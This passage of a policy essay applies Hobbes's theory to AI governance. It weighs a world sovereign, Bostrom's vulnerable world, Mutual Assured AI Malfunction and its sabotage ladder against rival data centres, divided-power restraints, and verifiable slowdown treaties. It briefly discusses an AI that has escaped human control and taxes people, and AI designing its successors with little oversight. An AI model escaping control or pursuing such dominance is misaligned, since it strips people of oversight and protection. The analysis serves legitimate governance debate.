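| Protected subjects | Most people can work and keep what they earn, despite more cyberattacks | Safe from foreign attack, but not from the authority itself |
| Survivable defeat | People survive most defeats, though perhaps not a nuclear war or a loss of control | No rival to defeat them, but a failed AI project could still kill everyone |
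| Time to respond | Years to answer a shift in power, minutes in a nuclear crisis | More time, because nobody would be racing |
| Rough parity | Holds between the nuclear powers | Ends on purpose |
| Rulers' dependence on subjects | Strong, since governments still live mostly on taxes from work | Weaker, since the authority would need no armies against rivals |

The second premise is a forecast, because AI has not yet brought most people anything like the misery Hobbes described. The fourth is doubtful even if the forecast is right. A single authority would give people more time and spare them wars between states, but it would weaken two of the checks on rulers that Hobbes relied on.

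Such an authority is also hard to limit to AI. If superintelligence can defeat every army, whoever controls it is sovereign over everything, whatever limits the founding treaty sets. If it can't, the authority needs some other way to make the United States and China obey, and both have nuclear weapons.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if they had been easy to make. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, some people would have done it, and cities would probably have become uninhabitable.

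Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

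AI could produce black balls of different kinds. If it helped small groups make plagues, the danger would resemble that of the easy nuclear bomb, and Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing, with constant surveillance of everyone, could stop it. If it let a state safely disarm a rival by striking first, ordinary governments would have a reason to attack. Policing citizens would do little to prevent that, and Bostrom suspects it might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. Bull similarly says that Hobbes's all-powerful sovereigns bring peace at home but make it harder to achieve abroad.

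Bostrom proposes effective global governance as protection against weapons that make a first strike safe. An authority able to impose its will on every state could ban such weapons and inspect for them, or keep a few itself in case anyone cheated.

A common power would help less against honest mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom has a separate category for inventions that would cause disaster even if everyone coordinated perfectly, and loss of control of a superintelligence might belong there. A world authority could take longer over safety than two racing states would, but if it misjudged the danger, no one else would be able to stop it.

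Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also offers no overall verdict on world government. The strongest part of his case is that governments can take decades to negotiate and set up an institution, while a new technology might give them only months to respond. That is a good reason to prepare early. But Bostrom admits that surveillance machinery, even on standby, makes oppression more likely, so people would face some added risk even if the danger never came.

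### World government on Hobbes's principles

*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from Hobbes's own theory. Sætra describes two arguments for it. The first treats states as similar enough to individuals that they have reason to make a covenant or, failing that, to unite through conquest. The second, which he develops, starts from individual people. Hobbes valued a state only for the peace it gives them, so if a world government would give them more peace, his theory favours one.

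The mildness claim is an obstacle to this, and Sætra deals with it by interpreting the state of nature as less extreme. Hobbes's individuals already live in families and larger groups, and in *De Cive* he calls a family "a little city". Sætra also follows the scholar Kinch Hoekstra, who showed that writers in Hobbes's time conventionally exaggerated by listing all the arts that uncivilised people lacked. On this reading, some industry survives in the state of nature, and today's states may be large groups that haven't yet left it.

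Sætra is probably right about the rhetoric, but the point counts against his conclusion as well as for it. If life without a government is less wretched than Hobbes said, people have less reason to escape it by giving one ruler unlimited power.

Sætra's two examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the environmental crisis. He writes that a system in which people must expect war is incompatible with Hobbes's philosophy. Yet Hobbes thought sovereigns had always been in a state of war, and he accepted this because their subjects could still work. Ukraine supports a narrower conclusion, that the mildness claim can fail for people under bombardment. Climate change is a better example, because a government can't protect its people from other countries' emissions. Sætra's case isn't about AI, but a serious risk of losing control of superintelligence would strengthen it more than either of his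 examples does, since most governments could do nothing to prevent an accident abroad.

Sætra acknowledges that a world state might be too large to govern, that the wars needed to create it could be worse than those it prevented, and that it might not be democratic. He concludes only that people should look for a safe way to set up a world state, and take it if they find one.

### Submitting to the winner

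If one state won the AI race decisively, it might become a world sovereign without anyone's agreement. Bull imagines a new Alexander close to ruling the whole world, when other governments can no longer protect anyone. He writes that in this situation a Hobbesian individual "would seem bound to submit". People have traditionally resisted such rulers in the name of the balance of power or the independence of nations, but Bull finds neither idea in Hobbes.

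If the United States or China used superintelligence to disarm everyone else, a French citizen would owe France no obedience once it couldn't protect her. She would owe obedience to the winner if the winner protected her. But she would have no reason to submit while French submarines still deterred an attack, because France would still be protecting her. Hobbes's theory therefore requires people to accept a victory that has already happened, but not to help bring it about.

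AI could make it less clear when a state has been defeated. In a passage that Bull quotes, Hobbes lets a subject submit once his person or his means of life are "within the guards of the enemy". In 1651 that meant soldiers nearby. A state that could switch off another country's electricity and payments from abroad might hold everyone's means of life without sending soldiers. The subjects could then be free to submit while their government was still in office.

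Hobbes noticed that foreign rule might be worse than native rule. In his *Dialogue*, the lawyer asks why people should mind being conquered if their own king can already take whatever he pleases. The philosopher replies that under William the Conqueror "it was a shame to be an Englishman". Bull thinks this is a good answer but doubts that anyone could derive it from *Leviathan*.

### A sovereign with no rivals

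In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes replies to readers who fear absolute power. He says the worst a government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war, and that sovereigns gain nothing from weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory".

This reply might not apply to a world sovereign armed with AI. Such a ruler would have no foreign enemy, so it would not need soldiers or war taxes, and if machines did the work, it might not need workers either. The competition between states that Kant credited with winning people some freedom would also end. Hobbes thought foreign war or quarrels among subjects could end sovereignty. A world sovereign with automated police might be safe from both, so a bad one could last indefinitely. Bostrom raises the same objection to his own proposal, saying that a world government under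 a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* is more hopeful. It is about an AI that has escaped human control, but its reasoning also applies to a human ruler. It argues that an acquisitive superintelligence with no rivals would have an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, and so would tax them rather than ruin them, as a rational autocrat would. If there were several such AIs, people could flee from one to another, which would limit what each could take.

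This depends on people producing something that the ruler can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose a woman produces goods worth 100 a year and pays 40 in tax. If machines using the same land and electricity would earn the ruler 30, he gains by leaving her in peace, but if they would earn him 60, he loses 20 a year by doing so. An encompassing interest therefore protects people as long as the ruler depends on their work, and the objection to a world sovereign is that this dependence may end.

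Whether a world sovereign is worth the risk depends on how likely and how bad the alternatives are. Suppose rivalry between states adds three percentage points to the chance of extinction, and a permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. If we ignore other harms, a world sovereign is the better choice only if it has less than a 6% chance of becoming such a tyranny. Rivalry might also end in one winner's tyranny, and each percentage point of that risk raises the 6% limit by one point. Nobody has reliable figures for any of this. But a government that nobody can remove would have to be very trustworthy to stay under the limit, and its founders would have to judge that before they gave it power.

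### The threat of mutual sabotage

The third premise, that only a common power can restrain states, is false if states can restrain one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that they can. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. Under this arrangement, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none should try.

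A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then get insiders or hackers to spoil the training of a model. If that failed, it could openly attack the power plants and cooling systems that serve the data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that large AI projects are so easy to damage that states already face this threat. It recommends building data centres far from cities and making each step of this escalation clear to rivals, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

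The paper recommends this over a moratorium or an American monopoly on superintelligence. It argues that states could neither verify nor enforce a moratorium well enough, and predicts that China would resist an American monopoly.

In one respect the threat is more believable than one of nuclear retaliation, because a government that wrecks a dangerous AI project removes the danger. But that also gives the government a motive to attack without waiting for the threat to work. Attacking a nuclear rival's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

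Much of the published criticism is about whether sabotage would work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence and its policy implications. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme, and cite the commentary and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the dispute.

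Abecassis's MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind the threat: that rivals can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress, and that interrupting it will prevent what comes next. A government may not know when a foreign laboratory's AI has begun designing its successor. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this difficulty, since a government will know when a bomb has destroyed one of its cities.

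Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, partly because they think, as Abecassis does, that powerful states may lack the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival that is racing ahead. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that national security officials will understand what is at stake. They add that if a state let AI design its successors with hardly any human oversight, even its allies would be alarmed, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

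That reply has become more convincing as warnings about AI have multiplied, but awareness is only part of what deterrence requires. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, describes the reasoning as a step from great powers fearing for their survival to using force against a rival's AI projects. A government might be frightened and still decide that bombing Virginia or Inner Mongolia was more dangerous than waiting.

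Sabotage may also only delay a project. Suppose a project is 12 months from completion when an attack destroys a third of its computers. If progress depends entirely on computing power, the work will now take 18 months, and the project's owner will have a grievance and a reason to hide the computers that are left.

The proposal also conflicts with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the American AI industry more resilient. Mutual sabotage requires projects to stay vulnerable, so that rivals can be confident of stopping them. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND commentators, also favours resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combined with restraint and assurances on both sides. Resilience seems safer if each state can control its own AI, because neither has to decide in a hurry whether to attack. But if one of them is about to lose control, a project that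 outsiders can't stop is much more dangerous than a vulnerable one.

Mutual sabotage would at best preserve rough parity. It would do little to protect subjects' work, because attacks on power stations that serve data centres could also cut power to towns. It would do nothing to make rulers depend on their people.

### Mutual restraint without a single ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that anarchy and rule by a single power are both dangerous, because people can suffer violence from rivals under anarchy and from their own ruler under a single power. He finds an alternative in the republican tradition, in which several powers each have the means to check the others. In a 1995 essay he called the early United States a "Philadelphian system", after the city where delegates wrote its constitution. The states gave up their separate foreign policies and accepted a common government,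 but they kept their own militias and the central army was small, so neither the states nor the central government could easily dominate the other.

In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply republican constitutionalism to controlling superintelligence. They argue for binding everyone who might build or own it, rather than trusting one state to use it well. In a line that Rendall and colleagues quote, they write that a superintelligence would have powers "humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If they are right, no constitution could reliably restrain a superintelligence once it existed, so the restraints would have to apply to its development.

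Such an arrangement might require several governments to approve any very large training project and let any of them stop it. No government would have to hand over its army, and none could use the shared controls to conquer the rest. This fits the five conditions better than a world sovereign because it gives states more time and leaves them roughly equal.

Hobbes would have objected. He blamed England's civil war partly on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared power, and he wrote in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". The American example gives him some support, since the states fought a civil war from 1861 to 1865 that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, about 2% of the population. But the divided constitution survived the war and has now lasted for more than two centuries, so Hobbes was wrong to think that divided power must soon collapse.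 It is harder to say whether rival states would accept such limits. The American states had just fought Britain together when they accepted theirs, and they shared a language and much of their law.

### Agreements to slow AI

A more modest course is for states to agree to slow AI without setting up a permanent power over them. Sætra points out that Hobbes thought some covenants bind people even in the state of nature. Someone who promises a ransom to save his life, for instance, has to pay it if no law forbids the payment. Hobbes is nevertheless often taken to rule out an agreement with no power to enforce it, because he says that covenants without the sword are only words. Bull explains that the rules of peace apply to sovereigns too, but that in practice sovereigns have to follow them only when it is safe. An agreement to slow AI therefore depends on each state being able to tell whether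 the other is cheating.

The largest AI projects are currently hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Only a few companies make the chips, so governments could keep a register of where they go. It is harder to check what the computers are doing, and neither side would want foreign inspectors reading its secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using an AI inspector, which could examine a project and report only whether the owner had broken the rules. Both governments would need to trust the inspector. They could test it beforehand but could probably never be sure of it.

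Imperfect inspection can work if cheating takes a long time. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They have a 92% chance of finding a project that takes two years, but only a 47% chance of finding one that takes six months. Faster AI research would make an agreement harder to police just when states most needed it.

Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, work that requires 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in four years and about 24 in eight. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips from space, but 24 chips would fit in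 a cupboard or two. An agreement that also slowed research on algorithms would delay this, but it would be difficult to enforce against individual researchers working on laptops.

An agreement could therefore delay the problem for years more easily than it could solve it permanently. The delay might still be very valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control AI.

Past agreements show how much inspection matters. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. Missiles are much easier to count than copies of an AI model, so a treaty on AI would probably have to concentrate on chips and data centres.

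Rendall and colleagues discuss other proposals, including an international agency to regulate superintelligence and an international monopoly on advanced research, modelled on the American plans of 1946 for atomic energy. They expect these to face some of the obstacles that defeated the atomic plans. They are more optimistic about joint research on safety, which could succeed even if everything else failed. It would make whoever first built a superintelligence more likely to know how to control it, and a government can share a method for controlling AI without giving away its lead. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, so governments would have to choose what to share.

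### Where governments stood in late 2026

No such agreement was in force by the autumn of 2026. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but announced no joint commitments. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Two months later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". This was a plain refusal of a common power, though it didn't rule out a treaty between two governments.

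Rendall and colleagues cite news reports from September 2026 in which President Trump played down calls to slow AI down and said that a smart president was all it took to rein it in. Yet his administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which they take as a sign that it doesn't consistently act as if it were in a race. They also quote AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. If he is right, China may be more willing to negotiate than many Americans assume.

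Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the American industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

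In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies building the most advanced AI to assess its risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

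David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to serve its own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because rules that Anthropic can easily afford might keep smaller competitors out. That is a reason to look closely at the details, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to make AI safer. Some of them, such as the power to block training, would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

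Chinese competition is a more serious problem for the plan. If American companies are only about three months ahead, as Raschka's comparison of models suggests, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the lead, and a second would use up the rest, unless Chinese companies waited too. Even if the lead is larger, an American law could slow only one side, and Congress would find it hard to keep the law in force if China caught up. The tools the July letter asked for would let each government check that the other was waiting.
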